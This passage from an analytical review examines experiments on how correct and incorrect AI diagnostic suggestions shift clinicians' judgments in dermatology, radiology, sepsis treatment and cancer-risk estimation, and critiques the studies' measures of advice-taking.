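The largest experiment on specialists gives a different impression of how much AI suggestions influence them. Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reports on 223 dermatologists, mostly recruited through an email to members of a German professional association. They averaged about 15 years in the specialty. Each rated 24 photographs on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, they saw the AI's answer on a second slider and could then revise their own rating.

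The researchers used simulated AI answers. They picked five of the 24 images at random to receive wrong answers, and told participants at the start that the system was 80% accurate, which was about right. Every answer was shown with fairly high confidence, 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, and without an explanation. Participants didn't learn which answers were wrong until they had finished.

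The dermatologists' accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on the five images with wrong advice and rose by about 3 on the 19 with correct advice. Because most of the advice was correct, their overall accuracy still rose, but only by 1 point, to about 65%. With gains and losses of this size, an AI that was right less than 70% of the time would have lowered their overall accuracy.

The doctors could have scored 79% by copying the AI, but on average they moved only about a tenth of the way toward its answer. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves about one time in ten. Being told that the system was 80% accurate may not have persuaded them, because a dermatologist who expects to be right nine times in ten has little reason to defer to it. Without feedback, they could not learn that their own accuracy on these photographs was about 64%.

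The scoring partly explains how people who barely changed their ratings lost 7 points. Küper counted a response as correct only if it was at least 61 for a malignant lesion or at most 40 for a benign one, so anything in between was wrong. A small shift toward the AI's answer can therefore make a right answer wrong much more easily than it can make a wrong one right. Suppose a dermatologist rates a melanoma at 64, sees the AI's wrong answer of 20, and moves a tenth of the way toward it. The new rating is just under 60, which counts as an error even though the dermatologist still leans toward melanoma. If the dermatologist instead starts at 36, wrongly leaning toward benign, and the AI correctly answers 80, moving a tenth of the way gives about 40, which is still wrong. Reaching 61 would take more than half the distance.

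Some of the 7 points therefore come from dermatologists who became unsure, rather than convinced that a cancer was harmless. In a clinic, an unsure doctor would often take a biopsy, and the patient would be fine.

The five images with wrong AI suggestions were also harder than the others. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists were right on 51% of their readings of those five and 67% of their readings of the rest. Random selection from only 24 images can easily produce a gap like this if everyone gets the same five. The 12 altered mammograms in the Dratsch experiment could also have been harder than the others by chance.

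Küper also reports that the more experienced dermatologists were less likely to be misled, and presents this as contradicting Tschandl and colleagues. But the two results are compatible. Tschandl and colleagues found that experts could be misled, which can be true even if experts are misled less often than beginners.

### The physicians who seemed immune

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that wrong suggestions hardly affected the doctors they tested. They ran two experiments. In one, 623 lay people took a short tutorial and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, looked at 12 photographs of skin disease and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic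 dermatitis (a common eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease, or a rare lymphoma of the skin.

The errors were real mistakes by the AI, but the researchers controlled how many each person saw. The AI was wrong on 2 of the lay people's 12 photographs and on an average of 2.5 of the physicians' 12. This made the AI look better to the physicians than it was. It was right on about 79% of the photographs they saw, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for each disease) was 48% for the four main conditions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw one of several kinds of explanation.

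When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 to 21.1 percentage points, depending on the explanation. They had been right 69.7% of the time on their own, so if they would have done about as well on these images without the AI, they lost between a fifth and a third of their correct answers. The physicians' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

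*Nature Medicine* published this research in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The accompanying publicity gave the physicians considerable credit. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news item from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a firewall, but one that weakens when physicians see the AI's answer first. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report for MIT News, Zewe writes that "clinicians caught AI errors".

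The physicians can't have caught many of the wrong suggestions, because without AI their first-listed diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, and their three guesses together included the right one only 16.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues note that this matches earlier research. The physicians had a single photograph, no medical history and no list to choose from, so the low scores don't mean they were bad doctors. But the scores do limit how much accuracy the physicians could lose. Even if they had dropped every correct answer when the AI disagreed, their accuracy would have fallen by 11.5 percentage points, less than the smallest loss among lay people.

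This is a floor effect, meaning that scores were already so low that they had almost no room to fall, so the experiment could have detected little harm from wrong advice. The 153 physicians judged about 380 cases that the AI got wrong, but only around half of the physicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which leaves about 190 cases with an unaided answer. If 11.5% of those answers were correct, wrong advice could have changed only about 22 correct answers, or five or six for each type of explanation. The true number may be lower, because the photographs the AI misdiagnosed were probably harder than average for people too.

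For safety, the accuracy of the physicians' final answers matters more than how much the wrong suggestions changed it. If their accuracy on the AI-wrong cases was close to their average, the unaided error rate (b) and the conditional error probability (q) were both about 90%. The AI caused few of these errors, but a human check that fails this often isn't resilient in any useful sense.

### Could the physicians have been resisting anyway?

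A low score alone doesn't prove that the physicians deferred to the AI. Recognizing a diagnosis is easier than thinking of one. A physician who would never have thought of pityriasis rosea may see that it fits the photograph once it is suggested, and may see equally well that a wrong suggestion doesn't fit. If so, physicians who do poorly on their own could still accept good suggestions and reject bad ones.

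The doctors did accept correct suggestions. With AI, the share of first-listed diagnoses that were correct rose by 21.5 percentage points to 33%. The share of lists that included the right diagnosis rose from 16.1% to nearly 60%, so most of those right answers must have come from the AI.

Accuracy can't show whether the physicians accepted the wrong suggestions just as readily. Suppose a physician is shown a case of Lyme disease, first guesses ringworm, and then switches to the AI's wrong answer, pityriasis rosea. The physician scores zero both times and so appears unaffected despite having followed the AI. The better measure would be how often the physicians' final answers included the AI's wrong diagnosis when their first answers hadn't. Xu and colleagues instead base their claim of resilience on changes in accuracy.

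Xu and colleagues' best reply to the floor-effect objection is a comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task. They report that the students relied more on the AI than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Because the task was the same, its difficulty can't explain the difference. But the statistical comparison uses a doubtful measure, which counts participants as "deferential" if they got every AI-wrong case wrong. A physician who has an 11.5% chance of getting each such case right, and sees 2.5 of them, will miss them all about 74% of the time, and so would count as deferential even without looking at the AI's answer.

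By this measure, people who know less will look more deferential simply because they get fewer hard cases right. The difference between students and physicians was also small, about 7 percentage points after adjustment for other characteristics. This is far too little evidence for Columbia DBMI's statement that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience."

The preprint's supplement says that physicians' performance drops when the AI is wrong, the opposite of what the main text says. The supplement bases this on a 35-point difference between the change in accuracy on AI-wrong cases and the change on AI-right cases. A gain of 35 points when the AI was right and no change when it was wrong would produce exactly that difference. So the main text describes the result correctly, although its explanation for the result is weak.

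### Why the losses differ so much

The table compares the four groups. The unaided accuracy in the first row comes from the main experiment with 302 raters, and the loss comes from the extension.

| Readers | How they answered | Wrong suggestions | Unaided accuracy, all cases | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 raters, beginners to experts | One of seven diagnoses | Planted | 63.6% | −6.3 points (median) |
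| 223 dermatologists | Slider, benign to malignant | Planted | 64% | −7 points |
| 153 primary care physicians | Typed diagnosis | Natural | 11.5% | About 0 |
| 623 lay people | Melanoma or mole | Natural | 69.7% | −14.6 to −21.1 points |

The first two losses are almost equal, which is odd given how differently people cite the experiments. They usually cite Tschandl and colleagues to warn that faulty AI misleads doctors, and Küper's study as an example of doctors who wouldn't listen to AI. Good advice helped the doctors in Tschandl's experiment by 9.5 points but Küper's dermatologists by only 3. By relying less on the AI, Küper's dermatologists missed most of its help and gained no visible protection from its errors, although the strict scoring probably exaggerates their loss from wrong advice.

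Information about the AI may account for some of the difference in benefit. Küper's participants heard that the system was wrong one time in five. The raters in the 2020 experiment had no prior information about its accuracy, but they saw a probability for each diagnosis, so they could follow a high-probability prediction and disregard a low-probability one. The form of the answer also matters, because a rater choosing among seven diagnoses must either switch or stay, while a slider encourages small adjustments that usually leave a wrong answer wrong.

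Lack of expertise probably explains some of the lay people's larger losses, but they also faced more convincing errors. In one case, the AI mistook an atypical mole for a melanoma. The written explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match, which was a reasonable observation and something the tutorial had taught participants to look for in melanoma. A randomly chosen wrong diagnosis would seldom have such good support. To separate the effects of expertise and plausibility, researchers would have to show dermatologists and lay people the same natural errors on the same images, using a task that both groups can do reasonably well unaided.

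All of the losses in the table seem to come from people who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A dermatology product that shows its answer as soon as the photograph opens could therefore do more harm than these experiments found.

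## Do other clinical tasks show the same effect?

In most experiments with chest X-rays, brain scans, ultrasound images and bone X-rays, clinicians made more mistakes when the AI was wrong, as they did in the mammography and dermatology experiments. Rosbach and colleagues also saw pathologists give up correct estimates after a wrong prediction. The size of the effect varies widely, and in one experiment the most experienced readers showed no overall effect. In the British eye-tracking experiment with mammograms, the AI's false alarms seemed to do less harm than its misses, but results from other tasks differ.

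### Chest X-rays with planted errors

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between readings. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan, which shows the lungs in more detail.

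The radiologists had no AI on the first occasion. On the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and an experimenter read the result aloud. The radiologists believed they were trying out a different AI program each time, but one of the researchers had chosen all the answers. The same 12 of the 90 answers were wrong each time: 4 cancers were labeled normal and 8 cancer-free patients were labeled abnormal.

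Because the radiologists had already read these 12 images without AI, the experiment measured both b and q. Without AI, they missed the four cancers in 2.7% of readings. With the wrong label, they missed the cancers in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings, depending on how the researchers displayed the AI's answer and whether they said they would keep that answer on record. For the eight cancer-free patients, the radiologists wrongly asked for a CT scan in 51.4% of readings without AI and in 80.5% to 86.0% with it.

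The images are unlikely to explain the result for the missed cancers, since the radiologists almost never missed these cancers on their own. But each error rate for missed cancers comes from only five people reading four images, because the researchers dropped a sixth radiologist who had guessed that the experiment might be about his or her own behavior. The unaided false-alarm rate is especially uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 82%. All six radiologists are also among the paper's nine authors, presumably having joined after they learned about the deception.

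Bernstein and colleagues planted the errors on images that radiologists were likely to read correctly, so that wrong AI suggestions had correct readings to overturn. They argue that this weakened the effect and that wrong AI would do more damage in practice. They are probably right about the final error rate, q. A real product is more likely to miss a faint cancer than an obvious one, and a radiologist who can barely see a cancer will more readily dismiss it when the AI misses it. But radiologists also miss more faint cancers without AI, so b would rise too, and the AI would not necessarily cause more errors. The argument also applies poorly to the false alarms, because the radiologists got about half of those images wrong without AI.

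### False marks on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the source of the earlier example of b and q, reports an experiment that used real false alarms from a commercial product. Ten of the 20 brain scans had at least one false mark, most often where a normal artery looped. Readers looked at the AI's marks first and then at the scan. Unlike in the chest X-ray experiment, readers had AI for some scans and not for others in both sessions, so a general change between the sessions can't explain the result.

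In the earlier example, the false marks reduced how often inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable", the lowest rating on the scale, from 19 of 30 ratings to 7. The moderately experienced readers' total fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and the very experienced readers' total did not change. Each group had only three people.

The lowest rating meant that an aneurysm was certainly not there, and the next was "likely not present", so a reader who moved from the first to the second still thought the patient probably didn't have one. When the researchers counted only "likely present" and "certainly present" as positive, overall specificity was 79% both with and without AI. For inexperienced readers, it fell from 81% without AI to 66% with it, but the drop was not statistically significant.

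The false marks still affected what inexperienced readers recommended. They asked for a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without AI and 21 times with it, but recommended an invasive examination of the arteries only once in each condition. The marks seem to have made these readers more cautious without convincing them that the patient had an aneurysm.

The same readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and 100% with it, so taking it away to protect these readers from false alarms would do more harm than good.

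The experiment tested readers on false alarms but included no aneurysms that the AI had missed, so the very experienced readers seem safer than the others only against false alarms. Their average reading time fell from 154 to 118 seconds with AI, which is fine if they saved that time on areas with nothing to find. Many readers also assumed that the software was tuned to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might overlook. A reader who believes this has a reason to trust an unmarked scan, so experience may protect less well against a missed aneurysm than against a false mark.

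### Mistakes on ultrasound and bone X-rays

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 American physicians looked for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 still images from pregnancy scans, once with a commercial AI and once without. Sonio, which makes the AI, employs some of the paper's authors. With AI, sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%.

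The AI disagreed with the expert panel's answer in 12% of cases. The physicians agreed with the AI 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and about three-quarters of the time when it raised a false alarm. The paper doesn't report how they did on those cases without AI, so neither figure shows how many errors the AI caused.

The AI's influence seems easier to see in its false alarms than in its misses. Without AI, the physicians missed 46% of all abnormalities, and they might have missed close to 70% of the ones the AI missed if those were harder than average. But they raised false alarms on only about 19% of normal images. For the AI's false alarms to have had no influence, those images would need to be about four times as misleading as the average normal image. Some probably were, since anatomy that looks odd to software may also look odd to a physician.

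The physicians' agreement with one another also rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when they used the AI, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Morisset and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it usually is. But when the AI is wrong, several physicians tend to make the same mistake, so asking a second physician who uses the same software adds less protection than it appears to.

A weaker AI helped its users less. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-ray images, and some also interpret them. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 arm and hand examinations in the experiment. Each participant judged three of these, chosen at random, on whatever device they had, often a phone. They gave their own answer, then saw a heatmap,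 and finally the AI's answer with its confidence.

When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%. The qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%.

This is weak evidence that wrong AI suggestions misled anyone. Rainey and colleagues report a statistically significant change in accuracy when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. Their percentages are averages across examinations, and the students' loss shrinks to about 6 points if every answer counts equally. The comparison is also uneven, because participants' first answers were about single images and their final answers were about whole examinations of two or more images. A fracture may show from one angle and not another, so a careful reader could answer "no fracture" for one image and still judge the examination correctly. Participants also judged the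 whole examination just before seeing the AI's verdict. Those answers would have made a better baseline, but the analysis left them out.

Before any AI feedback, the students were right 59.0% of the time on the examinations that the AI got wrong and only 44.3% of the time on those it got right. The qualified radiographers showed the same pattern, which runs against the worry that natural AI errors fall on the images that people also find hard. With 21 examinations and a flawed baseline, this could be an accident, but there is similar evidence from children with brittle bones. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* lists 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 where the AI had missed a fracture. Because those figures leave out the errors that most radiologists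 shared with the AI, we can't tell from them how often the check failed. But AI can clearly miss things that most experts can see, and deferring to it does the most harm in those cases.

### Diagnosis and treatment beyond the image

Hospital clinicians usually have more information than an image alone, which should make a wrong suggestion easier to spot. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states short descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of each patient's respiratory failure.

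The clinicians saw two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI model was systematically biased, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI, 2.9 percentage points higher with an ordinary model, and 11.3 points lower with a biased one.

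The Hospitalist, a trade publication, reported that the 11.3-point fall came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. This kind of bias would encourage that mistake. The figure may understate the effect of a wrong suggestion. A copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah describes a model biased for one of the three diagnoses, with ordinary predictions for the other two. If the researchers averaged over all three, the loss on the biased diagnosis could have been about three times as large. But the unaided score came from different patients, so some of the loss could reflect harder cases.

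Treatment decisions, unlike yes-or-no diagnoses, allow for partial agreement. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat six difficult cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 plans combining fluids with drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already rated every plan. The advice came from a real model that had done well on past patients overall but poorly on complex ones.

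Physicians working without AI chose a top-rated plan 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, even though the recommended plan was top-rated only 31.8% of the time. The improvement over unaided physicians could be due to chance, but physicians who saw a recommendation clearly did much better than they would have by always following it.

Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Poor advice also seemed to draw physicians toward plans one step away from the recommendation, such as the same fluids with one more drug. The share of these neighboring plans rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although this could be chance (p = 0.09). They were much more likely to be top-rated than plans farther away.

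Sivaraman and colleagues think that surprising advice made physicians reconsider the case and adapt the recommendation into something better. Anchoring is a simpler explanation. A physician who moves partway toward a poor recommendation will often end up next to it, and many of the good plans in these cases were there. With only six patients, the experiment can't show whether physicians found those plans through skill or because the plans happened to be close to the recommendation. If the good plans had been on the other side of the physician's first choice, the same partial move would have made treatment worse.

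### Misses and false alarms

The table compares the experiments that measured errors on the same images with and without AI. The last column gives the net share of right answers that readers lost. The mammography figures come from the British experiment by Taib and colleagues.

| Readers | AI's mistake | Error rate without AI (b) | Error rate with AI (q) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
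| Chest X-rays, 5 radiologists | Miss | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% | 18–31% |
| Chest X-rays, 5 radiologists | False alarm | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% | 60–71% |
| Brain scans, 3 inexperienced readers | False alarm | 37% | 77% | 63% |
| Brain scans, 3 very experienced readers | False alarm | 37% | 37% | None |
| Mammograms, 10 readers | Miss | 29% | 61% | 45% |
| Mammograms, 10 readers | False alarm | 79% | 61% | None (a gain) |

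In the chest X-ray experiment, readers given wrong labels lost a larger share of their right answers on X-rays without cancer than on those with it. Wrong labels multiplied the rate of missed cancers by about 8 to 12 and the rate of false alarms by less than 2, but the false alarm rate started above 50%, so it couldn't have doubled.

The low scores beside some of the marks probably help explain why the British readers did better with false alarms. The chest radiologists saw the word "Abnormal", with a box around the suspicious area in one of the three sessions, but no score that could reassure them.

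Agreeing with a false alarm can also have only minor consequences. The chest radiologists only had to ask for another scan, and the inexperienced readers of brain scans asked for many more MRI scans but no additional invasive examinations. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. So doctors may go along with a false alarm without believing it.

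The evidence on AI misses is thinner than the evidence on false alarms but more consistent. It is thinner because neither the aneurysm experiment nor the study of biased models tested misses properly. The chest radiologists and the British mammogram readers both missed more cancers when the AI had missed them. Bernstein and colleagues recount a similar result from a 2004 experiment with older mammography software, in which readers using the software found 21% of the cancers it had missed, compared with 46% for readers without it. A follow-up scan can correct a false alarm within weeks, but if the AI and the doctor both miss a cancer, the patient may not have another scan until symptoms appear.

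## How much weight do experts give to advice from an algorithm?

Most of the reader studies recorded whether a clinician's final answer was right, which misses changes in judgment that don't alter the decision. For example, a radiologist might lower her estimate of a woman's cancer risk from 60% to 40% after seeing a reassuring AI result, but still order the biopsy. Psychologists who study advice measure these partial shifts, so their results show how strongly an algorithm influences people even when their decision stays the same.

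They use the judge-advisor paradigm, which Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995. It is the human-first design with a number as the answer. The judge makes the first and final estimates, and the advisor supplies the advice in between. Harvey and Fischer introduced the weight of advice in 1997:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a general practitioner (GP) thinks that 10 in 100 patients like the one in front of her have cancer, a risk calculator estimates 30, and she settles on 16. She has moved 6 of the 20 points between her estimate and the calculator's, so the weight she gives its advice, w, is 0.3. If she had kept her 10, w would be 0, and if she had adopted the 30, it would be 1. Lowering her estimate to 6 would make w −0.2, and raising it to 34 would make it 1.2.

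Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a similar index in 1995 for anchoring experiments, where people usually give no first estimate. Experimenters show one group a high number and another a low number, then divide the gap between the groups' median answers by the gap between the two numbers. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the median answer was 25 when the wheel showed 10 and 45 when it showed 65, so the index is 20/55, or 0.36. If everyone moves the same share of the way from the answer they would otherwise have given to the number they are shown, the index equals w.

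### How far people usually move

Harvey and Fischer asked people to estimate the number of infected cattle in Britain from a map, then showed them advice that supposedly came from others doing the same task. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports that w, the weight people gave the advice, mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.3 across three such experiments. Soll and Larrick (2009) found an average of about 0.3, which has become the standard figure. So people move about as far toward another person's considered opinion as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects moved toward a number from a wheel.

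A w of 0.3 is usually too low for a person who wants to be accurate. Yaniv (2012) points out that an average of several judgments has less random error than the individual judgments. If the advisor is chosen at random from the same population as the judge, the best policy is to weight the two judgments equally (w = 0.5).

Psychologists offer several explanations for why people give advice too little weight. People know their own reasons but not the advisor's, they tend to be overconfident, and they may anchor on their own first estimate. The radiologist with "benign" already on her screen is instead anchored to the advice. Writing down an answer first gives a person a competing anchor, and Pálfi and colleagues expect that doctors who skip this step would end up closer to the algorithm.

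People respond to an advisor's record when they can see it. In a general-knowledge experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people paired with a poor advisor gave the advice a weight of 0.26, while those paired with a good one gave it 0.52. People with more expertise tend to give advice less weight, as the more knowledgeable participants did in *Receiving other people's advice*.

### Algorithms compared with human advisors

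In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people treat an algorithm's advice differently from a person's. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The researchers told some that the number came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The number was in fact the average of 415 earlier guesses, and was only a pound off. The average w was 0.45 among people told the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from other participants.

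The label had a similar effect when people forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether a stranger would find someone attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice more weight.

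Even so, people gave the algorithm less weight than they should have. In another experiment, participants learned that the human advice came from one person picked at random from 314, while the algorithm drew on all 314 estimates. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the person and close to 1 for the algorithm, but participants gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34.

Logg and colleagues gave four tasks to 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, and to 301 people recruited online. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph, forecast Tesla's car deliveries, and made two forecasts about world politics. The lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals discounted both. The weight the professionals gave to advice ranged from 0.15 to 0.30, according to Pálfi and colleagues,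 and was low even for the photograph task, where they had no special expertise.

Logg and colleagues conclude that this stubbornness made the professionals' forecasts less accurate than the lay people's. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three events. In one, the advice put the chance of sanctions over a cyberattack at 12%, and the sanctions did happen, so discounting the advice should have helped. The finding that the professionals gave the advice little weight is better supported.

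The idea that people distrust algorithms comes largely from a 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They found that seeing an algorithm make mistakes made people less willing to choose it over a less accurate human forecaster. As Logg and colleagues point out, many later papers cite this as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, but participants who hadn't seen any mistakes chose the algorithm more often than the human forecast.

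Meta-analyses have found that people prefer AI in some conditions and humans in others. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes one that covered 163 studies and tried to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 papers. It found that people favor AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise favor humans. Another, summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it.

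Doctors are in that position, but preferring one advisor to another doesn't determine how far someone moves toward either one's advice. A doctor could trust a colleague more than an algorithm and still give the algorithm a weight of 0.5. Doctors may also have little chance to develop the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. Pálfi and colleagues argue that a GP sees too few possible cancers, and learns the outcomes of too few, to judge whether a risk calculator is any good.

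### General practitioners and dermatologists

Pálfi and colleagues measured how much weight 157 GPs gave to QCancer, a risk calculator that some British practices have in their software. Each GP read 20 descriptions of invented patients and estimated how many people out of 100 with the same symptoms and risk factors would have colorectal cancer. The GPs then saw QCancer's figure and answered again. Those who wanted to keep their first answer had to retype it, so that they wouldn't keep it out of laziness.

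The average w was 0.54 and the median was 0.60, among the highest figures in research on advice. The GPs' first estimates differed from QCancer's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and they moved 10.2 points toward it, or about 62% of the gap. This percentage is higher than the average w, which counts every case equally, so the GPs must have tended to move a larger share of the way when they disagreed more with QCancer.

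Pálfi and colleagues found that GPs gave advice only slightly less weight as it moved further from their own estimate. This is surprising, because a common theory holds that people dismiss advice that is far from their own view. Earlier experiments had already cast doubt on the theory, and Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, concluded that the effect of distance is more complex than researchers had assumed. It would be reassuring for safety if doctors dismissed wildly wrong advice because it was far from their own estimate, but the GPs gave little sign of doing so.

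However, none of QCancer's figures was deliberately wrong. Its developers built it from the records of 2.5 million patients, and the descriptions included only facts that it takes into account. The GPs therefore had no information that QCancer lacked, and Pálfi and colleagues think the best weight was close to 1. With a real patient, a GP may notice something that the calculator doesn't consider, which is a good reason to give the calculator less weight. The GPs also knew when they signed up that the research was about algorithms, so those interested in algorithms may have been more likely to take part.

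Half of the GPs had read about how QCancer was developed and how accurate it was, but this made no clear difference to how far they moved their risk estimates towards the algorithm's. A companion paper, *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), reports that the informed GPs felt more positive about the algorithm by the end. Improving doctors' opinion of a tool evidently doesn't guarantee that they will follow it more.

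The dermatologists in Küper's study moved only about a tenth of the way toward the AI's answer, an average w of about 0.1. Küper counted movement away from the advice as negative, whereas Pálfi and colleagues set negative values to zero. That can't explain the difference between their results, because only nine of the GPs' 3,140 responses moved away from the algorithm's advice.

The tasks and the advisors differed more. GPs don't normally estimate a patient's cancer risk as a number, so they had little reason to defend their first figure. Judging whether a lesion looks malignant is central to a dermatologist's work, and these dermatologists had been told that the AI was wrong one time in five. In that respect they resemble the national security professionals. The two medical experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

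### Pathologists and the problem of the second look

Rosbach and colleagues studied how pathologists estimate the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue image, a task where software has an obvious advantage. Pathologists usually do this by eye, because counting takes too long, and they often disagree. The percentage matters because some genetic tests need a sample with enough tumor cells. For the test in this experiment, the threshold was 25%.

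The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other pathology staff member, and just over half had more than 15 years' experience. Each made estimates for 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, for the same 20 with it. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown, which somewhat increased the weight participants gave to the AI's estimates. Those estimates came from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and far off on many of the others.

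The researchers estimated the weights with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between participants:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

If an expert first estimates 40% and the AI predicts 60%, the formula gives a final estimate of about 48%, ignoring the constant. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own judgment did.

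The 0.44 is probably too high because the pathologists made a fresh estimate two weeks later, whereas the GPs and dermatologists revised an answer they had just given. If a pathologist carelessly puts an image at 20% when the correct figure is 40%, her second estimate would probably be closer to 40% even without help. If the AI's estimate is also 40%, the regression counts her correction as deference to the AI.

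This effect can be large. If the experts and the AI were equally accurate, the experts' errors in the two rounds were unrelated, and the experts never looked at the AI's prediction, the regression would still give the first estimate and the AI prediction equal weights, each somewhat under one half. Real experts partly repeat their errors, because an image that misleads them once tends to mislead them again, so the distortion here was presumably smaller. The AI also seems to have had some real influence, since the average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when there was no countdown. To measure that influence properly, the researchers would have needed a group that made the second estimate without AI.

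The same problem affects another result. Experts gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. But a fresh look tends to bring people closer to the truth, and therefore closer to the AI when the AI was more accurate than they were. The difference in weights is therefore not clear evidence that the experts could tell good advice from bad.

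The researchers' 7% automation bias rate is the share of estimates made with AI (38 of 560) in which the expert moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, the expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side, again matching the AI. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but it did not clearly help with the decision that matters for the genetic test. The difference between 38 and 29 is small enough to be chance.

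The low total of 67 switches doesn't show that pathologists were largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their own judgment. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same data, reads the total as a sign of this. But the 560 estimates include all those where the expert and the AI were already on the same side of the threshold, so there was nothing to switch. An expert can also move a long way, from 80% to 50% for example, without crossing the 25% threshold.

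### What an average weight leaves out

| People | Task | Average weight on the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 202 lay people (half saw the algorithm label) | A man's weight | 0.45 |
| 70 national security professionals | A man's weight and three forecasts | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| 157 general practitioners | Cancer risk | 0.54 |
| 223 dermatologists | Benign or malignant lesion | About 0.1 |
| 28 pathology experts | Percentage of tumor cells | 0.44 (probably too high) |

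Few of the GPs' responses gave roughly equal weight to QCancer and their own judgment, even though w averaged about 0.5. The GPs ignored QCancer completely in 29% of responses and adopted its figure outright in 27%. Only 12% of responses had a w between 0.4 and 0.6. Himmelstein (2022) reanalyzed three sets of advice-taking data, including that of Logg and colleagues, and found three peaks in each, as one would expect if people sometimes ignore advice, sometimes adopt it and sometimes compromise.

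When the advice is wrong, two groups of doctors with the same average w of 0.5 could harm very different numbers of patients. In one group, every doctor might move halfway toward the bad estimate and end up somewhat wrong. In the other, half might ignore the estimate while the rest adopt it and make the algorithm's mistake in full.

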